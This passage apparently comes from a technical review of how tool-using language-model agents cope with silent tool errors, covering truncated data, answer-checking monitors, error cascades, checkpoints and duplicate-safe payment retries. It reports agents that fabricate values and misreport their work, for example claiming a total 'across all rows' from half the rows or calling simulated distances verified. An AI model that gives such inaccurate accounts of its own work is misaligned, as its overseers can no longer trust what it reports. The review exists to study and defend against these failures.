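| Asked for a login | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Reported a locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one run, the agent had to find the total revenue in a table. The tool returned real figures but only half the rows, and gave no warning. The agent added the figures correctly and reported 32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", when the true total was 48,750.

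The 38.3% probably understates the danger of incomplete data. In 101 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it, or the fault changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears and bases its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. These cases therefore don't fit the other explanation they consider, in which an agent retries a failing call, runs short of steps and invents something.

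Another of their comparisons is weaker than it looks because it also partly measures the type of fault. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But a call that returns incomplete data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with this fault tend to fall into the second group whatever the agent does.

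A separate experiment gives better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, in about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. The rate was lower when the tool reported that data was unavailable than when it returned incomplete data, falling from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

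How often an agent fabricates also depends on the model. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Comparing only success rates can hide such differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of runs, more than three times as often.

When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without written reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on incomplete data. Kraishan, by contrast, found that models sold as reasoning models reported 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary versions from the same families. These results can both be true, because the ordinary versions could also write text between calls, and Kraishan counted only problems that an agent mentioned. An engineer should let the agent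 reason in writing, but shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will notice more errors.

### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. In an early version, a model judged whether the agent had made up its answer. That version rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so the researchers moved most of the final check into code.

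The finished monitor works in two stages. During the task, it waits until an error message has appeared. It then reviews each step and may correct the agent up to five times, for instance by telling it to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor runs these checks:

1. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent received and objects if the results differ.
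2. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it received.

After an objection, the agent may revise its answer and submit it once more, so a correct answer can survive a mistaken objection. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But on incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks but without the fourth check, it was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor.

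A check that uses only what the agent received can't show that something is missing. In the revenue example, the code adds up the rows the agent received and gets 32,000, which matches the answer. The agent has also answered the right question, so the answer passes. The first stage rarely helps either, because incomplete data produces no error message. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted.

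The monitor also has drawbacks. It made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and its rate of fabrication fell by 6.9 points. That is a good trade if a false answer does more harm than a missing one, as it would if the agent were ordering stock. Part of the drop in correct answers may be avoidable, because the monitor sometimes recalculated the wrong thing and rejected answers that were correct.

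### Noticing, fetching again and using the correction

Counting can reveal that a table is incomplete, but not that a plausible value in it is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, studied this second kind of error. They recorded runs of nine workflows from an e-commerce business and stopped each run at a chosen point. An agent then received the record up to that point and continued freely from there. In one place, the record contained either the correct value, a silent error or an explicit failure. They tested 167 cases, each in all three versions. Because every model received the same error after the same history, they could attribute the differences between versions to that one value.

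In one case, a man had spent a long time reading an article about shares. The researchers changed the article's category from Finance to Pet and asked GLM-5.2 which of the two subjects to recommend. GLM-5.2 looked at summaries of videos he had watched, which were about comedy and daily life. It took the lack of finance videos as support for an interest in pets and recommended cat food and cat litter.

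The ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51% to 56% when it reported a failure and returned no value, and 28% to 40% when it returned a wrong value without any warning.

An agent had to do three things to recover from a silent error. The first was to notice the problem, which happened in 21% to 34% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because, in RITE, an error counts as noticed only if the agent describes a problem and takes a step to deal with it.

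The agent then had to fetch the value again. In this benchmark, repeating the original call returns the correct value, but agents went back to that tool in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a silent error. Among agents that had noticed the problem, 65.5% of those that went back to the tool completed the task, compared with 38.7% of those that didn't.

Even then, some agents failed to use the correction. One agent received a time interval shifted by 140 seconds. It called the tool again, got the right times and fetched the right viewer comments. It then decided on its own that the opening of the broadcast lasted ten minutes, and based its answer on the wrong comment. Other agents added claims that the corrected data didn't support.

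The type of error made a large difference. The last column compares success with a silent error to success with the correct value:

| Type of error | Cases | Noticed | Task completed | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29.2% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
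| Similar words with another meaning | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or thing | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Similar but wrong person or thing | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Agents may have noticed so few wrong categories because a wrong category looks odd only when compared with the rest of the record. They noticed wrong numbers most often but still completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks that contained them. Some wrong numbers were harmless. For example, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds lead to the same decision if the limit is 60. But the researchers judged that 146 of the 167 errors would change the business result, and the agents did no better on those 146.

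Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, but they completed 31% of the tasks with early errors, compared with 40% of those with errors near the end. The completion rate was probably lower because more steps depend on an early value. The evidence is weak because only 13 of the errors came near the end.

All the success rates depend on a strict judge, another model called GLM-5, which counted a task as complete only if evidence supported every important claim in the answer. Six university participants reviewed 100 of the runs and accepted 89 answers by majority verdict, while GLM-5 accepted 69. Since 37 of these runs contained a silent error, the participants must have accepted at least 26 (70%) of the runs with errors. They had only about a minute per run and sometimes accepted answers that were roughly on the subject, so 89 is probably too high. The order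 of the three versions is more reliable than the percentages because the same judge scored all of them.

### Why agents recovered in another study

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, seems to contradict these results. It started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The researchers replaced one important tool result and let every later call return its real result. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

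Both studies found that agents miss errors, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the workshop study's agents reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong, and they usually missed wrong evidence that read fluently. The HotpotQA agents may have known the answer from training or found it in later results.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, provide a test of both explanations on the same set of questions. They varied only what the search tool returned and scored the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100:

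| What the search tool returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| A wrong first result, then correct ones | 39.1 | – |
| Wrong results every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o reached 80% of its normal score without any evidence, so it could answer many of these questions from memory. But when every result was wrong, it did far worse than it would have by ignoring the tool. Later correct results seem to matter more than a wrong first one, since Qwen2.5-7B kept 87% of its normal score when only the first result was wrong, and GPT-4o also did well.

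RITE's agents can't recover in either of these ways. A model can't remember what an anonymous customer likes to read, and each question is designed so that its answer depends on the corrupted value. The agent gets the correct value only if it decides to ask for it again, whereas a HotpotQA agent may find the right facts in its next search. The workshop study also began with runs that had all succeeded, while RITE's agents failed some tasks even with the correct value. With the corrupted value, they kept 35% to 53% of their normal success rate.

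Progress in models can't explain the gap, because RITE tested newer models and they did worse. RITE's models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from 2026. GPT-4.1 is from 2025, and Llama-3.3 and the models that Zhang, Wan and colleagues used are from 2024. Kaynar and colleagues combined two Llama models from 2024 with DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and older DeepSeek and Qwen models. None of these studies tested agents built on the newest models now on sale.

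The difference therefore probably comes mainly from the tasks, although nobody has run the same models on both tests. To judge which test an agent resembles, an engineer can ask where else the agent would get the correct information. An agent that researches public facts on many web pages resembles the HotpotQA agents. One that reads the level in tank 4 from a single sensor is much closer to RITE, because the level is not in the model's memory and the agent is unlikely to come across it in a later step.

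Seeing the original evidence also helps the agent. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about a picture and can call tools to analyse it. When an agent already had the right answer and a tool returned something false, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309) and kept the right one in the rest.

Some silent errors also leave an agent's actions unchanged. In 60.4% of Kraishan's trials with a silent error, files, bookings and other records ended in the same state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, so the errors made almost no measurable difference. As Kraishan points out, a wrong value that the agent only reads may change its report without changing its actions, and a manager could then act on the wrong figure.

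### Telling the model to doubt its tools

The easiest remedy is to give the agent an instruction, and five studies have tried this. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they had expected. Together, the models noticed 60.6% of silent errors without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. This reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when a tool refused permission, but the rate went from 38% to 40% on incomplete data, where an agent that thinks it has all the rows won't report any as missing.

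Zhang, Lin and colleagues went further and had three models consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 refetched values more than three times as often. But the completion rate rose only a little, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before. A warning also helped only a little in tests by Zhang, Wan and colleagues. In those tests, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more cautious words after its first result, so cautious language isn't a sign that an agent has discounted bad evidence.

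In *Tools Fail*, a short disclaimer did help models detect errors. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because those models judged a single output on request, while his agents had to notice an error in the middle of a longer plan. It therefore makes sense to use a separate call when asking a model to judge a result.

### What each check can catch

Agents handle explicit failures better than silent errors, so the harness should turn as many silent errors as possible into explicit failures before the model reads them. Different checks catch different errors. For the revenue table, they might look like this:

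| Check | Question for the revenue table | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Is every amount a number? | An error page or text in place of data | A wrong number |
| Range | Is the total close to those of earlier periods? | Impossible values and large jumps | 32,000, if revenue normally varies that much |
| Completeness count | Did the agent receive as many rows as the table contains? | Missing rows | Wrong values in a complete table |
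| Recomputation | Do the received rows add up to the reported total? | Invented or miscalculated totals | Missing rows and wrong values in the rows |
| Repeated call | Does the tool return the same rows again? | Brief faults | Faults that persist |
| Second source | Do the bank's records of payments agree? | Missing rows and wrong values | Errors that both sources share |

Format checks are simple, but they prevent damage. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites an incident in which an agent mistook a stored web error page for content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

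The completeness count is the right check for truncation, the error that most often misled Kaynar and colleagues' agents, provided that the expected number doesn't come from the truncated reply. Suppose the table has 40 rows and the tool returns 20. If the tool counts the rows after cutting them, it will report 20 of 20, so the count has to come from the database or the original file. The agents in that study had a command that counts the lines in a file, so some of them could have made this check. If no count is available, a known pattern in the data, such as one row for each day of the month, may reveal missing rows. The program that produces the table can also store its total, here 48,750, for the harness to compare with the sum of the rows it receives.

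None of the first four checks would have caught the article in the wrong category. "Pet" is a valid category, the record was complete and there was nothing to add up. The harness would have needed a second source, such as the article's text. As with the two instruments on tank 4, the second source is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's error.

Repeating the call worked in RITE because the researchers had corrupted the value only once. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a second request for incomplete data returned incomplete data again. Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a calculator that was wrong by about 10% and returned the same wrong result each time, so comparing two calls would not have revealed the error. The model solved 83% of school arithmetic problems with a working calculator, 52% without the calculator's results and 14% with the faulty one.

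A check also has to give the agent something it can do next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent replies. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the false results, but the answers improved only a little because the agent then had to rely on what it remembered. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the filter. *Outcome Monitors* describes an external check that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The list produced the improvement, since agents given only the warning did no better than agents with no check. For the revenue table, the harness should therefore withhold the 20 rows it received, report that 20 of 40 are missing, and name another tool that can read the whole table.

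False alarms limit how strict a check can be. Averaged over RITE's ten models, agents completed about 79% of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 54% when it failed explicitly and 33% when it returned a silent error. Turning a silent error into an explicit failure raises the completion rate by about 21 percentage points, while rejecting a correct value lowers it by about 25. When one value in 100 is wrong, even a check that catches every wrong value lowers the overall completion rate if it also rejects more than about 0.8% of the correct ones. A row count will rarely reject that many, but a range check that rejects the most unusual 5% of normal values will. The engineer can accept more false alarms before an irreversible action, where a wrong answer does far more harm than an unfinished task.

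## Limiting how far one error spreads through a chain of steps

Even a good check misses some errors, and later steps can build on them. How much this matters depends on the number of steps and where the checks are.

### The chain calculation

Suppose each step of a run has a 2% chance of producing a silent error, whatever happens in the other steps. The probability that a run of $n$ steps contains at least one error is

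$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

For 20 steps, this is 33%. If the agent or its harness catches and repairs 30% of errors where they occur, the chance per step falls to 1.4%, and 25% of runs still contain an error. A single check before the final action that stops 90% of the affected runs leaves 3%. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| Precaution | Runs that act on an error | Runs that the check stops | Runs that finish without an error |
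|---|---|---|---|
| None | 332 | 0 | 668 |
| Repair of 30% of errors where they occur | 246 | 0 | 754 |
| One check before the final action | 33 | 299 | 668 |
| Both | 25 | 221 | 754 |
| 5 steps instead of 20, without checks | 96 | 0 | 904 |

The final check prevents more wrong actions than the other methods, but it doesn't complete any more tasks, and someone has to redo the 299 runs it stops. Repairs and shorter chains increase the number of tasks that finish correctly. A final check also raises fewer false alarms than a check at every step. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, using it once stops about 7 of the 668 error-free runs, while using it after each of the 20 steps interrupts about 122 of them.

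In real runs, some errors don't affect the result and later steps can correct others, so the failure rate may be lower than the 33% this model predicts. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs it examined.

An error can also cause later errors. If the agent picks the wrong tank number in step 3, every later query returns data for the wrong tank. The share of runs with at least one error is still 33%, but correcting the tank number no longer repairs the run, because the wrong tank's data remains in the context.

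Steps that share a source don't fail independently. Suppose all 20 steps in a chain rely on one sensor that is wrong in 2% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong. Then only 2% of runs contain an error, but in those runs every step is wrong, so comparing the steps doesn't reveal the error.

### One wrong level and four tools

Suppose the liquid in tank 4 is again lighter than the sensor's density setting assumes, so the sensor reads 68.9% when the tank is 76.6% full. The agent calls four tools in turn:

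| Tool | Result | With the true level |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | 68.9% full | 76.6% full |
| Calculator | 37.3 cubic metres free | 28.1 cubic metres free |
| Delivery planner | A load of 35 fits, with 2.3 to spare | A load of 35 is 6.9 too large |
| Order system | Supplier confirms 35 for a free space of 37.3 | The delivery would spill 6.9 |

Only the sensor reading is wrong at its source, and the other three tools work correctly with the figure they receive. After the fourth call, the context contains four results that agree. If an operator asks whether the load will fit, the model can cite a sensor, a calculation, a plan and a supplier's confirmation. The supplier's system has only repeated the agent's own figure, but its confirmation looks especially convincing because it comes from another company.

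The agent then saves the note "Tank 4 has room for 37 cubic metres." The next morning, a technician corrects the density setting. The sensor now gives the right level, but the note doesn't change because nothing links it to the sensor. The note was already wrong when the agent saved it, rather than becoming outdated later.

A second agent, which schedules all deliveries, receives the message "Purchasing confirms 37 cubic metres free in tank 4". When it reads the corrected sensor, it finds only 28 cubic metres free. The message doesn't mention the sensor, so the second agent can't tell that the 37 came from the same instrument before the correction. It may treat the message as independent evidence against the corrected reading.

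### Evidence from failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly of agent teams answering research questions. In the runs where they could measure position, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent assigned to verify distances noted that they were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

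Such a belief can last for many turns. In an example the researchers take from another dataset, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The evidence that Claude's annotations are accurate is limited. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that label. However, the label marks the decisive mistake, which may come later than the origin. The researchers hand-checked the 11 runs in which Claude placed the origin after the labelled step, but they report no wider human check.

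A larger problem is that a sample of failed runs leaves out errors that later steps repaired. This also limits *Aegis* (2025), which analysed 142 failed runs and describes how retrieving the wrong data early makes all later steps incorrect. It excludes errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. *AgentDebug* also concludes from failed runs that one root error can spread through later decisions. It adds more direct evidence that finding the root error helps, since corrective feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%.

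### The effect of one wrong argument

A researcher has to run the same task with and without an error to measure its effect. Gurram (2026) did this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, testing seven models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, and ran the altered call.

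Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% without the altered argument to 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls all passed the tools' format checks, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second comparison is less rigorous because it selects pairs by what happened after the change. Of the 516 tasks that agents completed correctly without the altered argument, 286 went wrong with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

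The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the errors in unaltered runs came from the harness, which accepted a final answer written together with a tool call and ended the run without making the call. An agent that never uses its tools will also look robust in a test like this. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its score hardly changed.

The scoring method also changed the result. Gurram's main measure is a program that checks the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points, because it compared the answers with task descriptions that didn't contain the correct values. Earlier versions of the paper relied on such judges, but Gurram has replaced those measurements and withdrawn the claims about the stages at which agents reject errors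 or recover from them.

### Growth over 60 steps

Gurram's results show that an early error often persists, but not whether it grows. In *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a poster for the AAAI 2026 conference, Fan, Tan and colleagues studied error growth in chains of 10 to 60 steps. Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, alternated between retrieving stored data and answering questions. At each step, the researchers measured how far the answer was from a reference based on the tool's data, and added up these distances.

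Total distortion grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a 60-step chain accumulated about six times as much as a 10-step chain. Late steps added no more distortion on average than early ones.

The theory behind this result assumes that $\beta B < 1$, where $B$ is the number of later steps that an error affects directly and $\beta$ is the fraction of its strength that reaches each of them. If each error affects two later steps at 40% strength, each round of errors is 0.8 times as large as the one before, and the total is $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$ times the original error. At 60% strength, each round is 1.2 times as large as the last, and the total grows without limit.

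The poster therefore shows that errors needn't grow out of control under its conditions, but not that they stay under control in practice. The agents retrieved data repeatedly, which probably limits how much one answer influences the next. The poster also reports that measured distortion fell by up to about 80%, but this came from changing how the measure weighs exact facts against similar meaning, so it isn't evidence that the agents made fewer mistakes.

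### Systems of several agents

When several agents work together, an error does much more damage if all of them receive it than if only one does. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising a team, including voting and debate, with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

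Part of the difference is that more agents start with wrong information. But when only one agent is wrong, the others still have correct information to check its answer against. If three agents all take the level of tank 4 from the same database row, a vote among them won't catch an error in that row.

Other experiments suggest that errors can fade as agents revise each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about subjects such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original request and all the earlier texts. In the three-agent chains, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 21.3% remained false and 7.3% became worse.

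Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because agents deleted or "corrected" true statements. Much of the fall in the error score may also be due to the choice of models. Llama-3-70B's average matches the third agent's to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches that of the first agents. The main experiment therefore seems to have used GPT-5.3 first and Llama last every time, so it can't separate the effect of revision from the difference between the models.

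*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In its tests on six multi-agent frameworks, one false statement that the researchers planted led to widespread failure. This was a deliberate attack, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

### Whether errors compound, add up or fade

These results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. An error can persist without producing new ones, as it often did in Gurram's experiment. Even among Wang and colleagues' failed runs, agents kept and reused a wrong belief in 74 cases, but the researchers classified only 23 as cascades.

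The most likely explanation for the rest of the disagreement is that later steps had better access to correct information in some studies than in others. Jamshidi's agents could draw on what they had learned about photosynthesis in training, and Fan's agents retrieved data throughout the chain. Gurram's agents got the right value only if they chose to call the tool again, and when Yu's agents all received the same error, none had a correct version of the input. None of these studies varied only the access to correct information, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

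The delivery for tank 4 resembles the less favourable cases. The tank's current level isn't in any model's training data, and all four tool results depend on one sensor. The engineer should expect a wrong level to reach the order unless the system brings in another source. The level is also the first value in the chain, and RITE's agents completed fewer tasks when the error came early.

### Shortening the chain

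The simplest way to shorten the delivery chain is to replace several model steps with ordinary code. One tool can read the level, calculate the free space and choose the load. The model then can't miscopy a number or pass the wrong tank to the planner, but the sensor error remains. The programmer also has to write and maintain the tool, and the agent is somewhat less free to handle unusual cases.

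Every handover between agents is another step, so dividing the job among more agents doesn't shorten the chain. Wang and colleagues examined 59 runs of one system. In 10 of them, the manager agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one, so the agents that answered the question never received the real one.

### Keeping the source and time with each value

The saved note could read "37.3 cubic metres free, calculated from level sensor 4, 68.9% at 14:00, density setting of 3 May" instead of "Tank 4 has room for 37 cubic metres". The second agent could then see that the note and the new reading came from the same sensor. When the technician changes the density setting, the harness can find every value that depended on the old setting and mark it invalid.

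The harness should write this information itself, because a model can omit a source or invent one. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar software for data analysis, which records the inputs and results of each operation and rejects any new operation that conflicts with that record.

Wang and colleagues judged records of origin the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other kind of control. Most of these runs involved fabrication, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked. They didn't rerun the agents to test this. *From Spark to Fire* tested a layer that tracks where claims come from, and it kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

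Labels give the model more text to read at every later step. If each label takes 30 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and the context contains 50 values, the model reads 1,500 extra tokens per step. The harness can reduce this by keeping the full record elsewhere and showing the model a short reference. A label also shows only where a value came from, so the 68.9% would still have been wrong even with an accurate label.

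### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the harness can restore after an error. Saving one takes few resources, but restoring it can waste a lot of work. If an error enters a 50-step run at step 9 and becomes visible at step 42, the agent has to repeat more than 30 steps. Someone also has to trace the error back to step 9 first. Diagnostic tools such as *AgentRx* (2026) try to do this by locating the first critical failure that the agent never resolved.

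Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. A restored agent also needs the correction, or it may read the same wrong sensor and order the same load.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that restored agents can repeat actions they have already carried out, including payments. The harness should therefore keep its list of completed external actions outside the state it restores. The best time to save a checkpoint is just after an independent source has confirmed an important value, so that a later restart begins from the confirmed value.

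### Checking the original record before acting

The 3% in the chain calculation depends on a final check that stops 90% of affected runs, so an engineer has to test whether a real check comes close. Gurram's monitor showed no sign of picking out the bad runs. It stopped a run after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped 186 of 475 tasks. Without the monitor, the same model had got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the about 130 expected among 186 tasks chosen at random. Random variation between runs may explain part of this difference. One of the monitor's faults was that it treated list numbers and parts of dates as suspicious figures.

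Estimating the risk an agent inherits from earlier ones can help in choosing which steps to check, but the benefit seems small. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that, in sequential systems, tracking risk across several steps made its estimates about 3 percentage points more likely to rate a wrong step as riskier than a correct one.

Fetching the evidence again is more direct, and the agent doesn't have to do it at every step. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents either to every agent in a team or to one agent that their method selected. Giving them to one agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to all. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, more than 2 points lower with another, and 4 points higher with a third.

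Like the valve tool, the order tool should read the sensor for tank 4 itself just before it sends the delivery order, without using any figure from the context. It should then calculate the free space and compare it with the load. This takes one extra reading and catches a miscopied number, a wrong tank or a level that has changed since the first call.

It would not catch the wrong density, because the sensor would return 68.9% again. To catch that error, the tool needs data that doesn't depend on the density setting, such as readings from flow meters that measure the volume going in and out of the tank. If the meters show that the tank contains 92 cubic metres and the level sensor implies 83, the tool should refuse the order and report both figures.

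## Confirming that an action took effect

After the order tool has checked the level in tank 4 and sent the order, the agent still has to find out whether the order went through. The tool's reply is evidence of this, but it can wrongly indicate failure or success. A bank may carry out a payment and lose the connection before it can reply, while other services reply "success" when they have only queued the request.

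For the €8,800 invoice, the reply and the actual outcome can combine in four ways:

| | The payment went through | The payment did not go through |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports success | Record the payment | Find out whether the bank is still processing it. If it has failed, fix the cause and send it again |
| The tool reports an error or a timeout | Record the payment and don't send it again | Send it again once the first request can no longer take effect |

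If an agent sends a payment and gets a timeout or a general server error, it can't tell whether the payment went through, so it should check the account before doing anything else. Other errors show that the payment failed. If the bank refuses a payment because the account number is a digit short, no money has moved and the agent can correct the number.

### Ten thousand payments

Suppose a company attempts 10,000 payments and 2% of them time out, leaving 200 with an unknown outcome. If 60% of those 200 went through, an agent that resends them all pays 120 invoices twice, and an agent that never retries leaves 80 unpaid.

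An agent that checks for existing payments before sending any will send only the ones it can't find. If 120 payments have already gone through and each check has a 5% chance of reading old data, the agent will miss about 6 of them and pay those invoices twice.

This assumes that the bank had finished all 120 payments before the check. If it was still processing 30 of them, the check finds none of those 30 and misses about 5% of the other 90. The company then pays about 35 invoices twice.

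### The check-before-retry procedure

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds this check into a wrapper, ordinary software that sits between the agent and the tool:

1. The wrapper sends the request with a unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits and then tests a condition that must hold if the action worked. For an invoice, the record must exist and contain the right number and amount.
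4. If the condition holds, the wrapper reports success without sending anything again.
5. If the test is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and tests again.
6. If the condition doesn't hold, the wrapper sends the request again with the same number, up to a fixed limit.

The researchers tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one small Gemini model. The agent had to activate a customer and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% for the customer task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. Successful customer activations rose from 64% to 100%. The gains are large partly because the researchers had told the comparison agent to retry without checking. With 25 runs per setting, two of the six reductions in duplicates narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

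In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full procedure and 58% for blind retries. The gap between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but it suggests that an agent can often leave a missing action to a person instead of retrying it.

The procedure accepts a clear success reply without testing the condition, so it doesn't catch a reply that wrongly reports success. A test that only checks whether a record exists will accept an invoice without an amount. The wrapper in the published pseudocode also reports failure after its last retry without reading the reply, so an engineer should add a final test. If the original request is still in transit when the test runs, the test finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate.

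### Requests that are still on their way

Li (2026) measured the effect of this last case in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine models and six simulated services. Six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had taken effect and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs when the original request arrived 90 seconds late.

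Better reasoning can't remove this problem. Suppose an agent always resends a lost payment within time $T$, and its checks show the account as it was a time $\lambda$ earlier. If the original payment takes effect more than $T + \lambda$ after the timeout, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty account as if the payment had been lost, so it pays again.

Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li compared waiting with request numbers when the original arrived late. The percentages show how often every action happened exactly once:

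| Method | Original 90 seconds late | Original 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Average time per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts request numbers | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Request numbers did not prevent every duplicate because agents sometimes sent the first attempt without one or changed the number for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original number created a duplicate.

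Many programs also retry failed requests automatically, before the model sees any error. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An engineer should turn them off for any action that isn't safe to repeat.

### Request numbers, conditions, read-back and undo

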